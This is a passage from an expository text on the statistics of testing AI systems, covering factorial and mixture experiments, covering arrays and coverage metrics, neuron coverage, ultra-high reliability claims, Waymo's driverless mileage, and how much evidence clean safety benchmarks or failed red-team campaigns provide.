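The factors can also be parts of an AI system instead of conditions in the world. Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, present a program for running such experiments and check it on a system whose effects they partly knew in advance. The system answers questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They varied three factors:

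- The system looked up no paragraphs, took the top two from a search, or had a language model choose two from the top twelve.
- One of three language models, small, medium or large, wrote the answer.
- A final step was on or off, but it left the answer unchanged either way.

This gives 18 configurations, each of which answered the same 50 questions once. Another language model graded the answers 0, 1 or 2. Looking up paragraphs had to help, because the pool of about 500 contained the facts needed to answer every question. The final step could have no effect.

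The analysis recovered both. The average score was 0.75 without paragraphs, 1.48 with the search and 1.71 with the extra selection. It was 1.32 with the dummy step and 1.30 without it, a difference well within chance. Lukassen and colleagues also shuffled the grades among the answers 500 times, which removed any real effect. The analysis then gave false positives in 4.9% of tests, close to the intended 5%.

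They also found an interaction that they had not planted. Without paragraphs, the small model averaged 0.36 and the large one 1.13. With the extra selection, the averages were 1.59 and 1.78. A developer who started from the small model without paragraphs and changed one thing at a time would measure gains of 0.77 from the large model and 1.23 from the paragraphs, and would predict a score of 2.36 for the two together, above the scale's maximum of 2. Good configurations have little room to improve on this scale, which might explain the whole interaction, but it also appeared in a second analysis that treated the grades as ordered categories instead of numbers. A developer with good retrieval can therefore use a much smaller model with little loss of quality.

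The automated grader agreed with two human experts on a sample of 61 answers about as well as they agreed with each other. Lukassen and colleagues planned to use a mixed model to account for the difficulty of each question, but the program couldn't estimate that part and switched to a simpler analysis. It displayed a warning that the p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, were unstable, and that the effect sizes were more reliable. Each configuration answered each question only once, so the experiment also can't show how much a configuration's answers vary from run to run.

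### Paying coding agents to think longer

Many AI agents have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, measured what users get for the extra cost of higher effort. They asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to build statistical models of people playing a word game. The six factors were the agent, the task (predicting a player's next move or simulating whole games), which of two scores per task to optimise, three levels of effort, three choices of held-out games, and two amounts of training data. They ran all 144 combinations, and 140 runs produced valid results.

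The two agents' effort settings aren't equivalent, so He and colleagues analysed each agent separately for most purposes. Each combination of agent, task and score had 18 runs, six at each effort level. The researchers treated the held-out games and the amount of data as blocks, so that better results on an easy set of games could not be mistaken for an effect of effort.

Higher effort settings clearly increased the amount of work. Between the lowest and highest settings, the median number of new tokens rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. The programs they submitted grew from 165 and 127 lines, respectively, to about 260. The gain in quality was much less certain. The estimated trend was upwards for all four scores, but the overall test for an effect of effort was significant at the 5% level for only one, and not after correction for the four tests.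 This is weak evidence of a small gain, and it doesn't show that effort makes no difference.

He and colleagues also combined quality, money and time into one measure and found that more effort lowered it in all eight groups, significantly in seven. This result depends on giving cost and quality equal weight. Effort raises cost almost by definition, so only a large improvement in quality could have reversed the result. A user with an important problem might reasonably choose different weights.

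Each configuration ran only once, because a single run could take over 70 minutes and cost more than $33. The six runs at each level of effort differ in their held-out games or amount of data, so they partly serve as replicates. But if extra effort helps with some games and not others, the analysis treats that difference as noise. The experiment also had the kind of unplanned change that NIST warns about. For Codex on the prediction task, the wording of the instructions changed along with the amount of training data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

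### Factors that must add up to 100%

Some factors can't vary independently. If a training set has three classes, raising the share of one lowers the share of at least one other. Chemists and food scientists have the same problem with recipes and solve it with mixture experiments, in which the proportions in each run add up to one.

Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) applied this method to classifiers in *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*. They trained classifiers on seven mixtures of three classes: three with 98% of one class, three split almost evenly between two classes, and one with equal thirds. They used each mixture with two algorithms and two biological datasets, for 28 runs, which they repeated three times. They tested the trained classifiers on equal classes, on the same proportions as in training, and on roughly reversed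 proportions. For each class, they measured the probability that the classifier ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Balanced training data generally gave the best results under all three tests, but the benefit depended on the algorithm. When the test classes were equal, the fitted equation for one dataset gives XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, an average score of 0.95 after balanced training and 0.71 after training almost entirely on the first class. The corresponding scores for the neural network are 0.81 and 0.46, but it scores 0.86 when trained mostly on the third class, slightly better than with balanced data. An experiment with only one algorithm, or only one way of unbalancing the classes, could have led to a misleading rule.

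However, the factor named "algorithm" also changed the input. The neural network received a whole table of numbers for each example, while XGBoost received only the row totals, column totals and one further summary. The experiment therefore can't show whether XGBoost did better because of the algorithm or the input.

### Beyond the tested conditions

A well-run factorial experiment establishes the effects of the factors it varied, within the range of levels it tested. The road-sign engineers can conclude that the mud itself lowered accuracy, because they put it on the lens and kept the signs the same. They can't extend this conclusion to midnight or to twice as much mud. The equation gives a number for both, but they tested no photographs under those conditions.

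Factors that the experiment didn't deliberately vary also limit its conclusions. If all 4,000 photographs came from one model of camera, the interaction between dusk and dirt might disappear or get worse with a more sensitive model. Randomisation doesn't help here, because every run used the same model. It can prevent an unnamed factor that changes during the experiment, such as passing clouds, from systematically favouring one lens condition. But if dirt is harmful only under clouds, the experiment gives an average effect of dirt that applies to neither clear nor cloudy days.

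Engineers often create the conditions by computer because it is cheap and lets them change one thing at a time. But darkening a midday photograph doesn't reproduce dusk, when headlights dazzle the camera, longer exposures blur the sign and the sensor produces more noise, so the experiment measures only the effect of darkening. Simulated driving raises similar doubts. Mallak and Maalouf's simulator builds its scenes from recordings of real drives, so the surprisingly good results in towns at night may partly reflect differences between the recordings. They acknowledge that their levels are coarse and that their findings need confirmation on real roads.

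The road-sign engineers can check a synthetic change by photographing a few hundred of the same signs at real dusk. If the network reads 95% of the real photographs and 97% of the darkened ones, the darkened images understate the failure rate at dusk with a clean lens, giving 3% instead of 5%. The engineers need a separate check with a dirty lens, because headlight glare scattered by the mud may cause far more failures than the loss of light.

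## Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the road-sign engineers list ten conditions, each with an ordinary and a difficult level, such as day or dusk, a clean or dirty lens, and dry weather or rain. These give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Estimating all ten main effects and all 45 two-factor interactions would take at least 56 runs. But if the engineers only want to include every pair of levels from different conditions at least once, in case some pair makes the network fail, six runs are enough.

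### Covering arrays

The idea is easier to see with three factors. The engineers write down the four combinations of lighting and lens, then choose rain whenever exactly one of the other two conditions is difficult:

| Run | Lighting | Lens | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − |
| 2 | − | + | + |
| 3 | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − |

Any two columns contain −−, −+, +− and ++. Fewer than four runs can't achieve this, because two factors alone have four combinations.

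A covering array of strength t is a list of runs in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. The t-way coverage of a test set is the fraction of all such combinations that it contains. The four runs contain all 12 pairs, so their 2-way coverage is 100%. They contain four of the eight three-way combinations, so their 3-way coverage is 50%. One of the missing combinations is a dirty lens at dusk in the rain.

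Testers can also calculate the coverage of data they already have. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl by whether they have hair, whether they bear live young, and whether they live in the ocean or the woods. The four animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, or 83%. One missing pair is hair without live birth, which adding a platypus would cover.

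For ten factors, the engineers set every factor to − in the first run. In the other five runs, they set each factor to + three times, using a different three runs for each factor:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
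| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| 5 | − | + | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 6 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |

Any two different sets of three runs out of five share at least one run, which gives ++. Each set also contains a run that the other lacks, which gives +− and −+. The first run, where every factor is −, gives −−. Three runs can be chosen from five in ten ways, so six runs cover ten factors. The same method covers 126 factors in ten runs. According to NIST, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n for n factors with v levels each, so adding factors requires few extra tests, but raising the strength t requires many.

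Some combinations may be impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that can run on three operating systems with three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. A compatibility rule excludes two of the 36 combinations, and nine runs cover every valid pair of settings.

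Combining conditions in one run makes failures harder to diagnose. Each of runs 2 to 6 combines six difficult conditions, so if the network fails in run 4, the cause might be a single condition, any of the 45 pairs of levels in that run, or all the conditions together. The engineers need further runs to find the cause.

### Faults that involve few factors

Covering arrays come from software testing and rely on the finding that failures usually depend on only a few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a program that fails only if altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Any test that meets both conditions reveals the fault, whatever the other settings. In NIST's studies from 1999 to 2004, most failures involved one or two factors, and NIST has seen none that involved more than six. Qin and colleagues cite estimates that covering all pairs would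 detect over 70% of faults, and covering all three-way combinations would detect about 90%.

If every failure involves at most t factors, tests that cover all t-way combinations include every combination that can cause a failure, just as exhaustive testing would. The tests can't show that failures are limited to t factors, and NIST accepts that they don't guarantee finding every defect. However, Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and found that, for ordinary software like this, combination coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a set detects. A test set that covers most pairs can still miss many larger combinations. In NIST's figures, one set of tests of spacecraft component control covers 96% of pairs but only 47% of six-way combinations.

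The premise is doubtful for neural networks for two reasons. First, a faulty line of code fails whenever its conditions hold, but a difficult combination of conditions only makes a network fail more often. If a network misreads 20% of signs through a dirty lens at dusk, a test with one such photograph has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Engineers would need 14 independent photographs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

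The more serious difference is that a failure may depend on details that no listed factor describes. The network might misread a stop sign because the shadow of a branch crosses one letter. Two photographs can match on all ten factors and still get different answers. Listing the 2,700 colour values as factors doesn't solve this, because covering every pair of them would take at least 256², or 65,536, images, and most would look like noise.

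Some researchers use another network to find the factors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists one such method among combinatorial techniques. The method divides a learned, compressed description of the images into regions, then generates images to cover combinations of those regions. This can reach details that nobody thought to list, but the factors may not correspond to anything an engineer could name or look for on a road.

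Lanus and Freeman argue that combinations matter for AI because a task in which one feature predicts the answer seldom needs AI. This is a good reason to test combinations, but it doesn't show that combinations of six or fewer factors account for nearly all of a network's failures.

### Combinations missing from the training data

A network may do badly on combinations that it never met in training. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of this gap, set-difference coverage. For a test set T and a training set S, it is

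(number of t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (number of t-way combinations in T)

If the test photographs contain all 12 pairs of values for lighting, lens and rain, and the training photographs lack only the dirty lens at dusk, then 1/12, or about 8%, of the pairs in the test set are missing from the training set. Swapping the two sets gives 0%, because the test set contains every pair in the training set. Engineers can make the same comparison with photographs collected while the network is in use, and they don't need to know the correct answers for these unless the answer is itself one of the factors.

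In a study of planes in images of California, a classifier trained on the south of the state did worse in the north, but one trained on the north did not do worse in the south. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a set of slides on the work by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), reports that the southern images contained 88% of the pairs in the northern ones, while the northern images contained 98% of those in the southern ones. Accuracy dropped when the training images lacked 12% of the test region's pairs, but not when they lacked 2%. The study compared only two regions, so the link between missing pairs and accuracy could be a coincidence.

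Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a more detailed test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six angles. They described each image by four factors:

- which digit it showed;
- whether that digit contains a closed loop;
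- how much ink it used, in four bands;
- its position on a map of 25 squares, which they made with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

They then compared the pairs of levels in the upright and rotated images:

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
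| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the third column rises, but it has little relation to the last column, which measures combinations new to the network. The last column is 7% both at 15°, where the network does well, and at 75°, where it mostly fails. The third column's correlation with accuracy also vanished when Cody and colleagues left out the map, because the loop and ink factors barely change when a digit turns.

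Comparing images at the same angle gives better evidence. At 45°, the network correctly classified 49% of images whose pairs had all appeared in training, and 18% of images with at least one new pair. Images with new combinations are therefore harder to classify. However, 8,317 of the 10,000 images had no new pair. These images account for about three quarters of the errors at 45° and 93% at 30°, so an engineer who looked only for new combinations would miss most of the failures.

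Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, extended the work to six datasets, including wines, cars and tumours. They counted the combinations in the training data that were missing from the test items a classifier got right, and did the same for the items it got wrong. Coverage usually differed between the two groups, by an amount that depended heavily on the dataset. The difference may partly reflect group size, because a small group of errors would lack many combinations even if the errors were random.

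### Which factors limit where a network works

Coverage is only as useful as the list of factors. If the engineers leave out an important factor, they can't see the gap, and if they include irrelevant ones, they find gaps that don't matter. Lanus and colleagues developed a way to choose, which they call systematic inclusion and exclusion:

1. Build one test set that contains all the combinations of interest.
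2. Remove one combination from the training data and train a new network from scratch, keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same.
3. Compare the network's results on test images with and without the missing combination.
4. Repeat this for each combination, and keep the factors for which the difference is larger than chance would explain.

They applied this to RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft. They measured precision, the share of reported planes that were real, and recall, the share of real planes that the network found. These are the p-values:

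| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome, such as desert or forest | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.149 | 0.038 |
| Camera angle | 0.641 | 0.239 |

Lanus and Freeman count resolution as important for both measures and season as important for recall. Under a strict correction for ten tests, which requires a p-value below 0.005, only biome and hour of day remain significant. The experiment supports treating an unfamiliar biome as outside the network's known limits, but gives weaker evidence for concern about season.

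These coverage measures record only whether a combination is present. With one training photograph of a dirty lens at dusk, that combination counts as covered, although a network would probably need many to learn it. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge this problem and mention early work on measures that count how often each combination appears.

### Continuous conditions and predictions between tests

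Covering arrays need separate levels, but dirt and light vary continuously. Space-filling designs spread runs over the whole range of each factor. The best known is the Latin hypercube. For five runs, the engineers divide each factor's range into five equal slices and use each slice exactly once. The runs might pair light slices 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with dirt slices 1, 3, 5, 2 and 4, in that order. With 25 runs, a Latin hypercube tests 25 amounts of dirt, while a five-by-five grid tests only five.

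Designers also try to keep the runs far apart, because a design can use each slice once and still be poor. For example, pairing light levels 1 to 5 with dirt levels 1 to 5 in the same order uses each slice once, but then nobody can tell the effect of light from the effect of dirt.

The engineers can then fit a model that predicts the results between the tested points. A Gaussian process predicts each new result from the measured ones, giving the most weight to those from similar conditions. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the tested points.

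Lian, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Do-AIQ*, used this approach to study a program that finds wrong labels in training data. They varied two settings of the program, the share of wrong labels, the proportions of ten classes and the choice of dataset. They ran 2,000 combinations five times each, fitted a Gaussian process to 80% of the data, and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions of the program's detection accuracy were typically off by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a simple linear equation. These figures understate the error if the split put repeats of the same combination in both parts of the data, because the model would then have been fitted to nearly every combination it had to predict.

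### Predicting three changes from tests of two

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) predicts the effects of larger combinations from those of smaller ones. The program applies artificial changes, such as blur and darkening, to test inputs at severities from 0 to 5. With three kinds of change, there are 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the input unchanged, 15 use one change, 75 use two, and 125 use all three. The program tests the 91 combinations that use at most two changes and predicts the results for the other 125.

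Because changes often interact, TestifAI trains a random forest on the results of the 91 tests to predict accuracy under combined changes. The forest averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. If the changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each change would be enough. A network that keeps 90% accuracy under one change, 80% under a second and 70% under a third would then keep about 50% under all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

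Arif and colleagues tried this on five networks. Three classified handwritten digits, small photographs and German road signs, one detected objects in street scenes, and one judged whether two questions meant the same thing. They also ran all the combinations to check the predictions. More than 90% of the predicted accuracies were within 10 percentage points of the measured ones. That figure includes the 91 combinations that the forest had learned from, so it makes the method look better than it is. A harder check uses the 27 combinations in which all three changes have a severity of at least 3, none of which the forest had seen. The predicted average accuracy for these was off by at most 10.9 percentage points. The paper reports an overall aggregate error of under 7%.

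Skipping the 125 combinations saved 58% of the computation. TestifAI also stops a test early when successive batches of 100 inputs give nearly the same accuracy. Together, these steps cut computation by 83% for road signs and 62% for small photographs, but early stopping saved nothing further for the question pairs.

They also asked whether spreading the same number of tests at random over all the combinations would work better. Testing single changes first and then pairs gave more accurate predictions, with both three and four kinds of change. With four kinds, tests of at most two changes make up only 171 of the 1,296 combinations. This is evidence that tests of one or two changes provide much of the information about these networks, at least for the chosen changes. TestifAI also provides more information than a covering array, because it measures each pair on many inputs with the other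 changes switched off.

The method cannot detect an effect that appears only when three changes coincide. Arif and colleagues suggest running a few three-change tests where such effects seem likely, and found that these improved the predictions. They had also used some measured three-change results to choose the forest's settings, so a user without any might get slightly worse predictions. Some combinations make an image unrecognisable even to people, and a wrong answer on such an image is weak evidence about the network. TestifAI can also predict a standard image-quality score, but Arif and colleagues found pairs of images with equal scores where one was recognisable and the other was not.

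### Counting activated neurons

All these methods depend on someone choosing factors. Neuron coverage avoids this by using measurements from inside the network, so it isn't a black-box test. It is the share of neurons, the network's internal units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The idea comes from testing ordinary software, where testers count how many lines of a program their tests run, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs.

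A neuron isn't much like a line of code, since it can give a suitable output for one input and contribute to a mistake on the next. The measure is also easy to satisfy, because a few training inputs can activate every neuron, as *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out. The paper proposes stricter criteria based on a rule for testing aircraft software. One criterion requires a pair of inputs between which a single neuron in one layer switches on or off, the other neurons in that layer stay as they were, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result.

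Later researchers added many variants of coverage. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several on language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. If coverage tracks failures, adding inputs that make a model fail should raise it more than adding harmless noisy inputs, but the difference was only 0.32%. Coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. It measured variety better, behaving as intended in 26 of 33 cases for the spread of inputs and 30 of 33 for the range of categories. Using coverage to guide the search for misleading inputs produced only 3 to 5% more of them.

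Defenders of neuron coverage reply that the early measures were too crude. Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure called NLC, which replaces the threshold with the variance of each neuron's output and the covariance between neurons in a layer. It did better than earlier measures in their experiments. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't a measure of coverage, because adding tests can lower it. For example, if a neuron's outputs for two inputs are +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5.

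Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring inputs that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the inputs. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough. Kim and colleagues still consider it useful for guiding programs that generate varied tests.

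Cody and colleagues say that their MNIST results refute critics who found no correlation between neuron coverage and errors on natural inputs. But the MNIST results concern combinations of four hand-picked factors, not neurons, so they support a different measure of coverage.

### From coverage to a failure rate

Neither kind of coverage measures how often the network fails in use. The share of failed runs in a covering array doesn't either, because the array includes difficult combinations far more often than they occur in use. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes the same problem with real images. Its test images for an object detector were chosen to cover two-, three- and four-way combinations, and they resembled the training data less as the number of conditions in each combination rose.

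The engineers can weight each run by how often its conditions occur in use, as in the factorial experiment, but they also need an assumption about the combinations they didn't test. Suppose they take 500 photographs in each of the six runs for ten factors and the network reads them all correctly. The first run, with every condition ordinary, represents 70% of photographs in use. The other five are so rare that the 1,018 untested combinations make up almost all of the remaining 30%. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6% for the first run but about 30% overall, because the network might fail on every photograph in the untested combinations. If the engineers assume that it fails on at most 5% of those photographs, the overall limit drops to 1.9%. They would have to justify the 5% with other evidence, because covering every pair of conditions doesn't establish it.

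## Failures too rare to appear in the test

Civil aviation requires some safety-critical equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single machine. Any method that uses far fewer hours has to rely on an assumption or another kind of evidence instead.

### A billion hours without a failure

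*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

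Developers usually repair a program whenever a test reveals a fault, so its failure rate falls during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it. For one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, each repair reduced the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, according to the fitted curve, so 23 repairs would bring it low enough. But developers can't repair a fault until testing reveals it, and the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years to appear.

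Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a system makes one decision an hour and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops from 1.14 million years to 32 years. Flight controls read their sensors at least ten times a second, and real-time software tends to use all the computing power available, so tests can rarely run much faster.

Another idea is to build two separate systems and count a failure only when both fail. If each fails once in 32,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion demands. Testers could establish each system's rate with about 96,000 failure-free runs. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't confirm independence at this level, because measuring how often both systems fail together takes billions of runs. Independence is especially doubtful for neural networks,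 since similar models tend to fail on the same inputs.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. They concluded that even all this evidence combined fell short of what some real applications needed, often by several orders of magnitude. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the program that judges the outputs is right. If the road-sign engineers tested three billion photographs and one label in a million was wrong, they would have to sort through about 3,000 false failures.

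Littlewood and Strigini also said that their 1993 paper set no general limit on how reliable a system can be shown to be, although many readers took it to rule out any claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. A nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves huge networks of interacting programs.

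Some engineers reply that probabilities are useless for design faults, and that standards should require better practices instead. Others defend certifying aircraft software without any numerical demonstration on the grounds that testing is infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini answer that nobody can tell which practices are better without estimating how often the resulting systems fail. They consider it a benefit of the method that the calculation can show when the evidence supports little confidence. Their answer justifies doing the calculation, but a regulator may then still have to choose between accepting a weaker claim and keeping the system out of service.

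### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A careful design process or a partial proof may give them good reason to expect few failures, and a Bayesian calculation can include this expectation as a prior. But experts find it hard to give a probability for every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask experts for only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000."

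Let y be the claimed limit and x the expert's doubt, so y is 0.00001 and x is 0.01. Many priors fit this statement. The most pessimistic one gives probability 1 − x to a failure rate of exactly y and probability x to a system that fails every time. The probability of a failure on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

which is 1.001% here. Almost all of it comes from the expert's 1% of doubt. To support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be more than 99.9% confident in the stronger claim of 1 in 100,000.

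The question arose during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware system. Regulators accepted this figure based on how the software was designed and analyzed, and extensive testing later supported it. According to Bishop and colleagues, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000.

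Tests without failures can greatly lower the pessimistic figure. A system that always fails would fail on the first demand, so after 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case prior must assign the expert's 1% of doubt to a lower failure rate. The most damaging rate is about 1 in 1,000, at which a system still has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 demands. With the same expert statement, the probability of failure on the next demand is then at most 0.0014%, down from 1.001%.

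The same calculation can be applied to ultra-reliable systems. If an expert is 99% sure that a system never fails, about 3.7 million demands without a failure bring the probability of failure on the next one below one in a billion, whatever the failure rate might be if the system can fail. This probability is an average over the expert's beliefs, not a 95% limit on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini call the 99% a probability of perfection and treat proofs and careful development as evidence for it. Such confidence may be reasonable for a few lines of protection code, but a road-sign network that has already misread 120 photographs is known to be imperfect. The engineers would need some other argument to believe, before testing it, that its failure rate is very low.

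### 271 million driverless miles

American drivers kill so few people per mile that the same problem arises with self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, took the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three kinds of claim with 95% confidence:

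| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row uses the zero-failure formula. For the second, testers need to observe about 96 deaths or injuries, which is (1.96/0.2)². The third allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

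By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the table's first cell. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the 2013 human rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths, so it doesn't report them separately.

The record on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, compared with its estimate of about 1,020 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the figures are about three and 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 85% to 99% if the human estimate is right. An improvement this large takes far less driving to detect than the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example.

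These figures depend on the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Waymo adjusts this estimate for location, because crash rates differ between parts of a city, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It doesn't adjust for time of day. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

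The comparison covers ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow, and excludes freeways. It also combines every version of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers have long pooled different versions of other safety technologies. Pooling makes sense for measuring what the service has done so far, but it doesn't meet the first condition for a confidence bound on the current network, which is that the network's parameters stay fixed.

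If the latest version has driven ten million miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper limit on its serious-crash rate is 0.30 per million miles, which is above the human estimate of 0.21. It would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to bring that limit down to the human estimate. Counting miles driven by older versions assumes that the update did not make the system much worse. Waymo assesses each release before it goes on the road, and the good record of past releases is evidence that these assessments work, but it is weaker evidence about a rare fault that the latest update introduced.

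Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release therefore still stands, since Waymo accumulated most of this evidence by operating a taxi service.

### When a clean safety benchmark is informative

Language models can fail a safety test in ways that matter at rates far below 1%, because people send them billions of requests. Kaur calculates the probability that a model gets through a test without one harmful reply although it has a given rate of harm, and calls this false certification. The table gives the results in percent for several numbers of independent requests:

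| Harmful replies | 313 requests | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.1 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 36.8 |

The first two sizes are those of the public benchmarks StrongREJECT and AdvBench, and 2,100 is the largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined. Kaur argues against dismissing these benchmarks altogether, because seven of the eight keep false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1 in 100, though none keeps it that low when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000.

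The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should approve the model only if the test lowers the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. If an unsafe model causes harm on 1 in 100 requests and a safe one causes harm half as often, this takes 915 requests with no harm. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000 and the safe rate is still half that, it takes 9,204, and for an unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000 it takes 92,097.

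With 520 requests and a harm rate of 1 in 100, Kaur finds that a clean result carries more evidence than a single harmful reply. But both results favour a safer model with half that harm rate. The first model would give about five harmful replies on average and the safer one between two and three, so a single harmful reply is fewer than either would usually produce. At 1 in 1,000, a single harmful reply does count against the model, and more strongly than a clean result counts in its favour. Any reproducible harmful reply also proves that the model can produce one, while no number of clean replies can prove that it can't.

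Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of requests. In a hypothetical example, a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fails to break a new model. That failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean requests to provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Testers therefore need to know the team's success rate against both safe and unsafe models, and to estimate these rates they need reference models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. They also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of requests, because the attackers choose each request based on earlier replies.

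### Sampling difficult inputs on purpose

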